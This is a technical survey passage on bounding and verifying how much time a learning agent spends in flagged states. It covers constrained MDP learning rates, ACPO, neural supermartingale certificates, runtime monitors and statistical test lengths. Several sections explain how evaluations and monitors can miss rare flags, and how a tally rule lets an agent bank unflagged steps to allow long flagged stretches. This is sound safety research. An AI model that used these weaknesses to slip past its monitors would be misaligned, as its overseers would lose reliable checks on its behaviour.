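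Two papers from 2026 bound V(T) for weakly communicating MDPs. In such an MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. This excludes irreversible choices. If an agent can delete the only copy of a dataset but can also avoid ever doing so, its MDP is not weakly communicating, and neither result applies.

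Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, first prove that a suitable penalty weight exists. This was in doubt because memoryless policies can't achieve every solution of the linear program. For example, if an agent can either stay in its current state or move to a second one, the program allows it to spend half its time in each state without ever moving. No memoryless policy achieves this, but policies that move with a small enough probability come as close as desired. They show that all the unachievable solutions lie on the boundary of the program's feasible set and that all the set's corner points are achievable. The constrained problem therefore has the same optimal value as the linear program, and a penalty weight can enforce the limit.

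Their learning method divides the T steps into episodes and adjusts the penalty on cost as it learns. It applies to models whose transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, and it requires that some policy keeps the average cost below the limit by a known margin. Under these conditions, V(T) grows as T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier rate among computationally efficient methods for such models was T^(3/4).

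Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, reach a rate of √T for MDPs with few enough states to list in a table. A moving price keeps changing the reward that the agent is trying to maximise, which makes the learning error hard to control. Their method instead adds a running tally z of V to the agent's state. The tally rises by 0.99 at each flagged step and falls by 0.01 at every other step. If a step changes the tally from z to z′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus Φ(z) − Φ(z′), where

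Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0,
Φ(z) = Λ · z² / (2W) for 0 < z ≤ W,
Φ(z) = Λ · (z − W/2) for z > W.

A flagged step carries no penalty while the tally is well below zero. Above zero, the penalty grows with the tally until it levels off at about Λ. The agent always has access to the tally and to how its next step will change it, so it only has to learn the environment. Over a whole run, the changes in Φ add up to its final value, so the agent's total is its ordinary reward minus Φ of the final tally.

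The difference between the two rates is large. Suppose the constants in both bounds were 1 and an agent were allowed 10,000 flagged steps in a million, or 1%. At the √T rate, the agent could exceed that limit by 1,000 steps, which would make 1.1% of its steps flagged. At the T^(2/3) rate, it could exceed the limit by 10,000 steps, which would make the share 2%, and the largest possible share would fall to 1.1% only after a billion steps. The real constants depend on the MDP.

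The faster rate also requires the learner to know the number of steps in advance, the margin by which some policy beats the limit, and how strongly the starting state affects the totals under the best policy. The method is efficient in that its computing time is polynomial, but that time grows with S² · A · T^(5/2). Even for two states, two actions and a million steps, this is about 8 · 10¹⁵ operations.

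The tally also lets unflagged steps offset later flagged ones. After 100,000 steps without a flag, the tally stands at −1,000, and the agent can then stay in the flagged state for about 1,010 steps in a row before the tally goes above zero. Agent B's normal and flagged stretches have these same average lengths. A designer could prevent this by never letting the tally fall below zero, but this rule is stricter than a share limit, and the √T proof does not cover it.

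| Where the agent learns | Main assumptions | Bound on flagged time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, relaxed feasibility | Known bounds B and H | Final policy at most ε above the limit |
| Simulator, strict feasibility | Known bounds B and H, known margin | Final policy within the limit |
| On the job, with a price | Weakly communicating linear model, known margin | V(T) of order T^(2/3) |
| On the job, with a tally | Weakly communicating small model, known margin | V(T) of order √T |

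### ACPO

None of these methods has a guarantee for a policy in the form of a large neural network. ACPO, short for average-constrained policy optimization, is a method for this case. It changes the policy only slightly at each update, so that data from the old policy still describes the new one. An update has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average reward and average cost.
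2. Estimate the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward the agent collects in total after taking it than by following the policy. Do the same for cost.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward advantage for which the current average cost plus the expected cost advantage stays within the limit. A second condition keeps the new policy's action probabilities within a distance δ of the old ones.
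4. If no such policy exists, take a recovery step that lowers the cost, and shorten it until the estimates satisfy the constraint.

Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit. The bound grows with δ, the current excess, the largest expected cost advantage and a constant σ that measures how slowly the chain mixes. It assumes that the chain is ergodic under every policy. For a two-state agent, σ is 1/√(a + b), or about 3.2 for agent A and 32 for agent B.

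This constant makes the published bound look too optimistic for slowly mixing agents, although the experiments don't depend on the bound. The proof uses a lemma that limits the change in long-run shares to σ times the average change in action probabilities. Suppose agent A's normal state has one action that always leads to the flagged state and another that almost never does, and the agent chooses the first with a probability of about 0.001. If this probability rises to 0.002, the flagged share rises by 0.98 percentage points, from 1% to 1.98%. The lemma allows a rise of only about 0.31 points. In this example the correct factor is 1/(a + b), the square of σ, which is about 10 for agent A and would be about 1,000 for agent B. The older, larger constant that Agnihotri and colleagues wanted to improve on does hold here.

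The experiments used four simulated tasks called Gather, Circle, Grid and Bottleneck. In Gather and Circle, the agent controlled either a point mass or an ant-like robot. The agent's observations had 9 to 96 dimensions, and its policy was a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, with five runs per task. Every 1,000 steps, Agnihotri and colleagues evaluated the current policy on ten trajectories of 1,000 steps each. They trained CPO and two other discounted methods with γ = 0.999.

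| Gain in average reward from ACPO | Over CPO | Over PCPO, a variant of CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Point mass, Gather | 52.5% | 36.1% |
| Ant, Gather | 41.1% | 61.5% |

In Gather, ACPO kept the average cost close to its threshold, so the gains did not come from breaking the constraint more often. It exceeded the threshold more in Grid and Bottleneck, the two tasks with the most dimensions. Two other methods, which penalize cost, earned the least reward in four of the task variants and still broke the constraint. These results are good evidence that ACPO is a better training method than its competitors on these tasks, but weaker evidence that it keeps to a limit, since it did so only approximately and least well on the hardest tasks.

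Such a test may not detect a rare flag. If agent B went through one of these evaluations and started each trajectory in the normal state, there would be about a 90% chance that none of the ten trajectories contained a flag. Training is not much longer than agent B's normal stretches. In 100,000 steps, the agent has a 37% chance of never entering the flagged state, in which case it can't learn the right penalty for that state.

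The evaluations also removed the randomness from the policy. This is common practice, but the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. The agent that should choose "fast" at 25% of normal steps would always choose "careful" if an evaluator took its most likely action, and would show no flagged time. If the deployed agent samples its actions, as it did in training, the evaluator has measured the cost of a different policy.

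The agents were trained and evaluated in the same environment, so the results don't show what happens when the environment changes. If agent A's probability of entering the flagged state doubles after deployment, the share of time it spends there rises to almost 2%. A frozen policy does nothing to correct this, because the penalty or constraint applied only during training.

### Learning temporal goals without resets

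Average-reward learning can also be used for goals written in temporal logic. Kazemi and colleagues study absolute liveness properties, which are properties that still hold if any finite sequence of steps is added to the start of a run that satisfies them. An example is F G ¬flagged, which means that from some point on, the agent is never flagged. Such goals suit an agent that learns in a single unbroken run, because no early mistake can make them unachievable.

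To turn a goal into rewards, Kazemi and colleagues run an automaton for the goal alongside the environment and give the agent a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. For some goals, such as "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", the automaton has to commit to one half and can't return to the other if that choice turns out to be wrong. The agent therefore gets an extra action that resets the automaton, but not the environment, at a penalty c. The penalty has to be large enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile. That threshold depends on the unknown environment, so they tuned the penalty by hand. In most of the tests with a single goal, −1 was enough, but one needed −150.

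The agent learns by differential Q-learning. It keeps a value Q(s, u) for each state s and action u, and an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average reward. After each step, which leads from s to s′, it computes

δ = reward − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u),

then adds α · δ to Q(s, u) and η · α · δ to r̄, where α and η are step sizes. No discount factor is involved.

The estimate r̄ converges to the right value if, among other conditions, the agent can get from every state to every other and updates every state-action pair infinitely often. To meet the second condition, the agent has to keep returning to the flagged states and trying every action there. This is fine in a simulator, but it means the guarantee can't be used where flagged steps do real harm.

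In the first experiment, the agents learned without any resets of the environment. Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two discounted methods, one from Hahn and colleagues (2019) and one from Bozkurt and colleagues (2020). On each benchmark, they trained each method with 200 random settings for 10 million steps per setting. On many benchmarks, no setting of the older methods produced a policy that met the goal. The new method had some successful settings on every benchmark, though many others failed.

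In the second experiment, the discounted methods could reset the environment, and all settings were the best found by hand-tuning. A selection of the ten benchmarks shows how much the results varied.

| Benchmark | States | Training steps of new method | New method | 2019 method | 2020 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 16 | 500,000 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
| windy | 123 | 1 million | 1.40 s | 1.81 s | 2.61 s |
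| adverse | 202 | 10 million | 8.51 s | 7.09 s | 12.56 s |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 12 million | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 1.5 million | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The new method learned fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and tied on one, but it was slower than both other methods on the two largest. Since it does not learn consistently faster, its advantage is that it needs no resets.

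A goal such as F G ¬flagged can't replace a 1% limit. If the agent can reach every state from every other, the best probability of achieving an absolute liveness goal is either 0 or 1. For F G ¬flagged, this probability is 0 where the environment can flag the agent at any moment, as with agents A and B. Every policy then has probability 0 of achieving the goal, so the goal, like a total ban, doesn't help in choosing between policies.

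Kazemi and colleagues also let the agent maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies that achieve the goal. At each step, the agent has a small chance of being asked to show that it can still reach an accepting transition, and it receives a penalty until it does. The agent achieved the goal with probability 1 in all seven small tests. Its average reward was within 0.004 of the optimum in six tests and 0.1 below it in the seventh. This method ranks the goal above the reward but sets no numerical limits.

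### Limits on the probability of a property

*Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) does include such a limit. Omega-regular properties are properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and they include all LTL formulas. The agent maximises the probability of one omega-regular property while keeping the probability of another above a threshold. In one example, the agent chooses between a safe action and a riskier one that leads to an unsafe state 40% of the time but is more likely to reach the target. If the agent must stay safe with probability at least 0.9, it should take the riskier action a quarter of the time.

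Finite automata can't measure frequencies, so neither property can limit flagged time to 1%. The constraint can, for example, require a probability of at least 0.9 that the agent is never flagged. Wagner and colleagues prove that some optimal policy chooses at random between two fixed policies at the start and follows the chosen one from then on. One of the two may be much less safe than the other. Like the random choice between "fast" and "careful", this satisfies the constraint only on average over deployments.

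They also translate the problem into one with an average reward and an average-reward constraint. Translating the objective and the constraint separately can fail, because some runs that satisfy a property may earn no reward. Their construction therefore uses a shared memory that records every transition seen so far. The agent must commit to staying within a set of states, and then earns 1 per step for each property that this set allows it to satisfy. If it breaks its commitment, it earns nothing until it sees a new transition. Once it has seen every transition, it can't recover from a broken commitment, so the translated problem isn't weakly communicating, and methods that assume weak communication lose their guarantees.

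To learn a policy, Wagner and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities from experience and solve a linear program for the estimated model. As the number of observations grows without bound, the excess over the constraint and the loss in the objective both tend to 0 with probability 1. They point out that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of observations fixed in advance. They report no experiments.

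For example, an agent may be able to stay in a harmless state but have a probability of 10⁻⁹ at each step of moving to a permanently flagged one. After a million steps in the harmless state, it has almost certainly not seen this happen, so the estimated model gives it a 100% chance of never being flagged, when the true chance is 0. Similarly, the estimated long-run share of time in flagged states is 0%, when the true share is 100%. Wei and colleagues can guarantee a result from finitely many samples because they assume a bound B on the time the agent takes to settle in a recurrent class. In this example, B would have to be at least a billion steps, and the number of samples grows in proportion to B.

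## Machine-checked certificates for neural-network policies

The guarantees for learned policies in the previous section depend on assumptions that a designer can't confirm from a finite amount of data, such as a bound on how long the agent takes to settle. A certificate, which is a machine-checked function on states, needs no such bound, but the designer has to know how the environment responds to each action.

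### Why the finite methods stop short

The balance equations and the linear program need at least one unknown for every state. A pendulum has infinitely many states because its angle and speed are real numbers. A designer can divide them into cells, as Omidi and colleagues did with their 161-by-161 grid. At the same resolution, four state variables need about 670 million cells, and six need about 17 trillion. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes this growth, known as state-space explosion, as the main weakness of methods that replace a continuous model with a finite one.

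A second difficulty is that a neural network policy's action can vary within a cell. No single set of transition probabilities is then right for the whole cell, so the designer has to bound the error.

Abate divides the certificate approach into a proof rule and a certificate. The proof rule is a list of conditions on a function, together with a theorem that the desired property holds if some function meets them. The certificate is a function that does. The main condition compares the function's value in a state with its expected value one step later, so checking the certificate never requires following the agent for more than one step.

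### The drift rule

For a share limit, the proof rule is short. Let V assign a non-negative number to every state, and suppose that for some constant c and every state s,

E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s) − 1 + c if s is flagged, and
E[V(next state)] ≤ V(s) + c otherwise.

V is like a reserve of flagged time. Each flagged step uses up 1 on average, and every step, flagged or not, adds at most c. Since the reserve can't fall below zero, the agent can't keep using it faster than it fills.

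To turn this into a bound, write Vₖ for the value of V at step k. Averaging the condition over all runs gives

E[Vₖ₊₁] ≤ E[Vₖ] − P(flagged at step k) + c.

Now add up these inequalities for the first n steps. All the intermediate values of V cancel, which leaves

E[F(n)] ≤ V(start) − E[Vₙ] + c · n,

where F(n) is again the number of flagged steps among the first n. Because E[Vₙ] is at least 0, dropping it and dividing by n gives

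E[F(n)] / n ≤ c + V(start) / n.

The expected share over a deployment of n steps is therefore at most c plus a correction that shrinks as n grows.

This is a special case of the comparison theorem, and the standard source is Meyn and Tweedie's textbook on Markov chains. *Running in Circles* (2014) applies the theorem to packets on ring networks and derives it from Dynkin's formula, a general version of the summation above. *Random-Time, State-Dependent Stochastic Drift for Markov Chains* (2010) uses the theorem to bound the long-run mean of a cost function. If the cost is 1 in flagged states and 0 elsewhere, that mean is the flagged share.

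For agents A and B, let V be 0 in the normal state and let c be 0.01. In the flagged state, let V be 10 for agent A and 1,000 for agent B.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected next V from normal | 0.001 · 10 = 0.01 | 0.00001 · 1,000 = 0.01 |
| Allowed | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 | 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 |
| Expected next V from flagged | 0.901 · 10 = 9.01 | 0.99901 · 1,000 = 999.01 |
| Allowed | 10 − 1 + 0.01 = 9.01 | 1,000 − 1 + 0.01 = 999.01 |

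Both functions meet the condition with equality, so the 1% bound is exact in the long run. The values 10 and 1,000 are also the two agents' bias spans from the previous section.

If the agent starts in the normal state, V(start) is 0 and the expected share is at most 1% for every n. If it starts in the flagged state, the correction is 10/n for agent A and 1,000/n for agent B.

| Steps, starting flagged | Agent A: bound | Agent A: exact | Agent B: bound | Agent B: exact |
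|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.00% | 1.99% | 101% | 63.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.10% | 1.10% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001% | 1.001% | 1.10% | 1.10% |

Over the first 1,000 steps, the bound for agent B is at least 100%, so it does not restrict the share. After 10,000 steps, the bound is nearly exact for both agents. Unlike a long-run limit, the certificate bounds the share over a finite deployment. The designer does not need to estimate the mixing time separately because V(start) already accounts for it.

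### What the rule implies for single runs

The drift rule bounds an expectation, but it also constrains individual runs, because its condition must hold in every state the agent can reach. Agent C meets an expectation bound of 1% but has no certificate for a 1% limit, because one run in a hundred ends up permanently flagged. In the permanent flagged state, the drift rule with c = 0.01 requires V to fall by at least 0.99 per step, but V never changes there, whichever function is chosen.

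If V has an upper limit R, the long-run share is at most c on almost every run. On any one run, the flagged count can exceed c · n + V(start) only if V repeatedly rises by more than its expected amount. These surprises average out to zero over time. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds sums of such surprises, shows that with probability at least 95%

F(n) ≤ c · n + V(start) + R · √(1.5 · n).

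For agent A, starting in the normal state, this gives a share of at most 2.2% over a million steps and 1.04% over a billion. For agent B, it gives no useful bound over a million steps and a bound of 4.9% over a billion. These bounds are loose, since agent A's share over a million steps rarely exceeds 1.1%. But they follow from the certificate alone and would hold for any agent with the same c, R and starting value.

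### How the learner-verifier loop works

In a small finite model, a linear program can find V and the smallest possible c. In a continuous world, V is an unknown function of real numbers, and recent work represents it with a neural network. So far, researchers have done this for properties other than a share limit. The best-documented is the reach-avoid property, which requires the agent to reach a target before entering any unsafe state, with probability at least ρ.

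Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, build on a certificate called a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current one. The certificate V is non-negative and has to meet three conditions:

1. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
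2. V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
3. Outside the target, wherever V is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected next value of V is lower than the current one by at least some fixed ε > 0.

For ρ = 0.99, V would have to rise from at most 1 to at least 100 before the agent could be unsafe. Because V is non-negative and falls on average, the probability of this is at most 1/100. V also can't keep falling by ε forever, so if V stays below 100, the agent eventually reaches the target.

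A neural network can represent V, but testing it at sample points doesn't prove that the conditions hold in between. The method therefore alternates between a learner and a verifier:

1. The designer trains a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. The learner trains V on random states to reduce violations of the three conditions. It adjusts the policy at the same time.
3. The verifier divides the state space into cells and tests a stricter version of the conditions at the centre of each one. The extra strictness covers the most that V, the policy and the environment could change between the centre and the edge.
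4. If a cell fails only because it is too large, the verifier splits it. If the centre itself violates a condition, the verifier returns the failed cells to the learner as counterexamples, and the loop repeats.

When every cell passes, V is a valid certificate. The verifier still uses a grid, so the method doesn't avoid the growth in the number of cells. But it tests each cell separately, without solving equations that link it to all the others, and a graphics processor can test many at once.

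The certificate applies to the policy the loop outputs, which may differ from the one it started with. The learner optimizes only the certificate conditions, not the original reward, so the policy could become worse at anything the reach-avoid property doesn't cover.

### Probabilities, dimensions and times

The stricter test depends on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change with distance. A high required probability ρ makes this constant large. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In one of their examples, with ρ = 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times wider in each dimension, which reduces the number of cells in two dimensions by a factor of at least 3,600. They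 also compute tighter Lipschitz constants for the networks.

The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. The table gives the highest probability that the method verified on each task and the average time it took, excluding the initial training of the policy.

| Task | State dimensions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s |
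| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s |
| Preliminary test | 4 | 99.99% | up to 90 min |

Without the two improvements, the same loop reached only 80% on the pendulum and collision tasks and failed on the harder linear layout. The four-dimensional test succeeded for 5 of 10 random seeds. By comparison, the agents in the ACPO experiments had observations with 9 to 96 dimensions.

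In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) extend continuous-time reach-avoid certificates to higher dimensions, up to five. They compute the worst possible violation in each cell and train the network to bring the total to zero, at which point the certificate is valid. This replaces alternating between training and a separate check, and it can train the policy and certificate together.

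For systems with at least ten dimensions, they replace the cells with random samples. This weakens the guarantee. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except in a region that has low probability under the sampling distribution. But the agent may visit states with quite different frequencies. If its policy steers towards the exceptional region, the agent could spend most of its time there, without any guarantee from the certificate.

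A reach-avoid certificate covers an agent's behavior only until it reaches the target, whatever the certified probability. An agent that reaches the target safely and is flagged at every later step still satisfies the reach-avoid property, even though its long-run share of time in flagged states is 100%.

### Certificates for a share of zero

Persistence properties do concern the long run, because they require the agent to enter a region and remain there forever. If the agent does this and the region contains no flagged states, the long-run share of time it spends in flagged states is 0. If the agent enters and stays in such a region with probability at least 99%, the expected share is at most 1%.

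In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) certify that a system reaches a target region, avoids unsafe states on the way, and then stays in the target. To prove that it stays, they look for a function that is much lower somewhere inside the target than on the target's boundary. Their examples have two dimensions. For a pendulum controlled by a neural network, verification took an average of about three checks, at about 15 seconds each. For a random process from financial mathematics, controlled by a simple formula, it took an average of about 11 checks, at about 21 seconds each.

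The theorem behind these certificates assumes that the noise vanishes at the point where the system comes to rest. But the pendulum equations in the paper have noise of constant strength, which eventually pushes the pendulum out of any bounded region. The probability that it stays in the region forever is therefore 0, whatever value the certificate gives. For a system like this, as for agents A and B, a limit on the share of time spent outside the region is a more suitable requirement.

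*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) describes Streett supermartingales for omega-regular properties, which include persistence. To prove that an agent is flagged only finitely often, one needs a non-negative function W whose expected value falls by at least ε after each flagged step and doesn't rise after any other. Dividing W by ε gives the drift rule with c = 0. The expected number of flagged steps over the infinite run is then at most W(start)/ε, so the long-run share is 0. Allowing a positive c is the only change needed to certify a 1% limit.

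Abate and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning can supply such functions. With a suitable reward, if a policy satisfies the property with probability 1, subtracting its value function from a constant gives a Streett supermartingale. They tested this on a finite grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly. A similar approach might work for the drift rule, since an average-cost learner already estimates the values 10 and 1,000 for agents A and B.

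Other recent work extends the theory of omega-regular certificates but doesn't test it on neural policies:

- Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, give the first certificate for any omega-regular property that has to hold with at least a stated probability, such as 0.9, instead of with probability 1. Their algorithm requires polynomial equations for the system and the policy, and they tested it on random walks.
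- Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) show that, if a system has countably many states and satisfies an omega-regular property with probability 1, a certificate always exists. A failed search therefore means that the search was too limited or that the property is false.
- *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the function never be negative, with experiments on 170 synthetic programs.

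### Why a non-zero share is harder

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a certificate that bounds the long-run share of time a neural policy spends in flagged states at a non-zero value. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) comes closest. It bounds a neural controller's total discounted cost by a quadratic function of the starting state, and its proof adds up one-step inequalities as the drift rule does. But only the starting state is random, and the cost is quadratic in states and actions. A designer could scale this cost to be at least 1 in every flagged state, which would bound the discounted number of flagged steps but not their long-run share.

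In principle, the learner-verifier loop could use the drift rule in place of the reach-avoid conditions. The verifier would treat a cell as flagged if any part of it is. The main difficulty is probably that a small limit leaves little room for error. V neither rises nor falls on average in the long run, so if the true flagged share is x, the gap between the two sides of the drift condition averages c − x, which is at most 0.01 for a 1% limit.

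The verifier needs part of this gap to allow for the width of each cell. Suppose V rises by 10 over a distance of 1, as it might for a system like agent A, and the verifier uses one Lipschitz constant everywhere. Even if the policy and environment don't amplify the error, the cells can be no wider than about 0.001. A region of width 1 then needs about a million cells in two dimensions and a trillion in four. If V rises by 1,000, as for agent B, the verifier needs 100 times as many cells along each axis.

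Taking logarithms doesn't solve this problem for the drift rule, because V counts flagged steps and has to fall by nearly 1 at each of them, so its scale is fixed. A reach-avoid certificate can be rescaled because it only has to keep its values at the starting and unsafe states far enough apart. Using smaller cells where V is steep, or computing a separate Lipschitz constant for each region, might be more useful.

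### Known dynamics and known noise

All these proofs assume a model of the environment. Badings and colleagues need the function that computes the next state from the current state, the action and a random disturbance, as well as the probability distribution of that disturbance. They also assume that the states and disturbances are bounded and that small changes in state or action have limited effects. Neustroev and colleagues assume known equations for the average motion and the noise. Training can use samples, but the final check uses the full model. If the model is wrong, the certificate may not hold for the real system.

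A designer can reduce this dependence by checking the inequality for a range of models. For agent A, V = 10 in the flagged state satisfies the drift rule whenever the probability of entering that state is at most 0.001 and the probability of leaving it is at least 0.099. These probabilities can change from step to step within those limits, because the proof applies the inequality to each step separately. A wider range makes the guarantee more robust but may require a larger c.

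A certificate can also help detect a wrong model after deployment. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor that observes the states of a single run and tests whether V behaves as the certificate requires. Its general condition lets the permitted change in V depend on the state, so it includes the drift rule, although the paper doesn't apply it to limits on the share of time spent in flagged states.

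The monitor runs the test as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, bets a fraction of it that V will rise by more than the certificate allows. As long as the condition holds, no betting strategy can increase the expected wealth. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the system runs, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

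For agent A, the monitor could stake about 0.1% of its wealth at each normal step. It loses the stake if the agent remains normal and roughly doubles its wealth if the agent enters the flagged state. With an entry probability of 0.001, the gains and losses balance on average. If that probability doubles, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 7,700 normal steps. For agent B, a doubled entry probability typically takes about 775,000 normal steps to detect, during which the agent enters the flagged state about 15 times and stays about a thousand steps each time.

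## Sampled runs and how much testing confirms a small share

A tester can estimate the long-run share of flagged steps without the known model of the environment that a certificate requires. The tester runs the agent for n steps, records which ones are flagged, and divides their number by n. The estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how many flagged episodes the run contains.

### How long to watch agents A and B

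Suppose a two-state agent has a long-run flagged share p, and the test begins at a random point in a very long run. Let Xᵢ be 1 if step i is flagged and 0 otherwise. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p), so if the steps were independent, the observed share would have variance p(1 − p)/n. But one flagged step makes others nearby more likely. With r = 1 − a − b, the probability of being flagged k steps after a flagged step is p + (1 − p) · rᵏ, so two steps that are k apart have covariance p(1 − p) · rᵏ. Adding the covariances of all pairs gives, for large n, a variance of about

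p(1 − p)/n · (1 + 2r + 2r² + 2r³ + …) = p(1 − p)/n · (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one. The table shows how long a test has to be for a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

| | Independent steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| (1 + r)/(1 − r) | 1 | 19 | 1,999 |
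| Steps needed | 9,900 | about 188,000 | about 19.8 million |
| Time at one step every ten seconds | 28 hours | 22 days | over six years |
| Flagged episodes in that time | about 98 | about 186 | about 196 |

The tests of A and B both contain a little under 200 episodes. Agent B needs about a hundred times as many steps because its episodes are about a hundred times as far apart.

Even these tests don't confirm a 1% limit for either agent, because both have a share of exactly 1%. To claim with 95% confidence that the share is at most 1%, the tester needs an observed share of 0.84% or less, which is about 1.64 standard errors below the limit. An agent with a true share of 1% would pass such a test about one time in twenty. A designer who wants the agent to pass reliably has to aim for a share well below 1% or run a longer test. Halving the standard error takes four times as many steps.

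A 10,000-step test takes a little over a day. If agent B starts in the normal state, the test has a 90% chance of containing no flagged step. Among tests that do contain one, the average share of flagged steps is about 9.5%, which means few tests give a figure close to 1%.

A test that records no flags still puts an upper limit on the entry probability a. If a were above 0.0003, 10,000 normal steps would contain at least one entry with probability 95% or more, so the tester can rule out such values with 95% confidence. But the record contains no exits, so it gives no information about the exit probability b. With a = 0.0003 and agent B's value of b, the long-run share would be 23%. If the agent never left the flagged state, the share would be 100%.

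### Why many short runs do not replace long ones

Running copies in parallel avoids the six-year wait but can underestimate the share. If 10,000 copies of agent B each run for 1,980 steps, they complete 19.8 million steps in five and a half hours. But if every copy starts in the normal state, the average share is about 0.57%, because the runs end before B has mixed. The standard error is only about 0.05 percentage points, so the tester would wrongly conclude that B is well within the limit. Adding more copies would reduce the standard error but would not bring the average closer to 1%.

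Parallel testing works if each run is much longer than the mixing time. With 100 copies running for 198,000 steps each, the expected share is 0.995%, and the test takes 23 days.

The short runs also allow a better estimate than the 0.57%. On average, they include about 197 entries in 19.7 million normal steps and 111 exits in 112,000 flagged steps. The tester can use these counts to estimate a and b separately, then compute a/(a + b). The result is near 1%, with a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points. If a simulator lets the tester start copies in the flagged state, estimating b takes few steps. Entries are still rare, so even the best split between normal and flagged starts takes about 12 million steps to reach a standard error of 0.1 percentage points.

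Computing the share from a and b assumes the agent has only two states. Suppose the agent sometimes enters a different flagged state that looks the same to the tester, so that one flagged episode in a hundred lasts a million steps. The true long-run share is then about 10%. The short runs would contain only about two of these long episodes and cut both off, so the estimate would stay close to 1%.

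### Estimating the error from the run itself

The formula for the standard error uses a and b, which the tester doesn't know. The tester can instead estimate the error by the method of batch means, which divides a long run into equal batches, computes the flagged share of each, and uses the spread of these shares. *A spatial algorithm for the analysis of transportation systems* (2020) applies this method to simulated transport, using the tool MultiVeStA to check whether a steady-state value is below a given threshold.

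The batches have to be much longer than the mixing time, or neighbouring batches will be correlated. For a million-step run of agent B, the true standard error is about 0.44 percentage points, but batches of 1,000 steps would give an estimate of about 0.27. If the run contains no flags, every batch has a share of 0, so the estimated error is also 0.

Estimating the mixing time from the same data would therefore help. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the number of steps after which, from any start, the probability of being in any given set of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value. By this definition, the mixing time is 14 steps for agent A and 1,376 for agent B. The paper's method estimates the spectral gap γ, which for A and B equals a + b. The mixing time lies between (1/γ − 1) · ln 2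 and (1/γ) · ln(4/π), where π is the long-run share of the rarest state. For agent B, these bounds are about 700 and 6,000 steps.

A small gap is hard to estimate directly, because consecutive steps of agent B are almost always the same and a gap of 0.001 is hard to distinguish from 0. Hsu and colleagues therefore also look at every second step, then every fourth, every eighth and so on, until the thinned chain has an estimated gap above 0.31. They then convert that estimate into one for the original chain. For agent B, the estimate should first exceed 0.31 at every 512th step, where the gap is about 0.40. Thinning reduces the run length in their guarantee from the order of 1/(π · γ³) to the order of 1/(π · γ), apart from logarithmic factors. For agent B, this is a reduction from 100 billion steps to 100,000, before constants.

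The tester doesn't know π or γ and so can't use these run lengths to decide when to stop. Hsu and colleagues also give the first confidence interval for the mixing time that depends only on the observed run. Its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

No method can reliably estimate a chain's spectral gap from too short a run. Hsu and colleagues prove that any estimator that sees at most 1/(4π) steps, where π is the long-run share of time spent in the rarest state, will miss the gap by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 on some two-state chain, even a fast-mixing one. For a flagged share of one in a million, 1/(4π) is 250,000 steps. If a listed state has not yet appeared, their basic estimator returns a gap of 0, which gives no upper limit on the mixing time. This is safe, but the tester must know that the state exists in order to list it.

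These results cover reversible chains, in which the agent moves from s to t as often as from t to s in the long run. Every two-state chain is reversible, but the chain for an agent that works through a cycle of tasks usually isn't. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) extends single-run estimation to non-reversible chains by using a different measure, the pseudo-spectral gap. *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (Wolfer, 2019) estimates the mixing time more directly and gives generally more practical confidence intervals.

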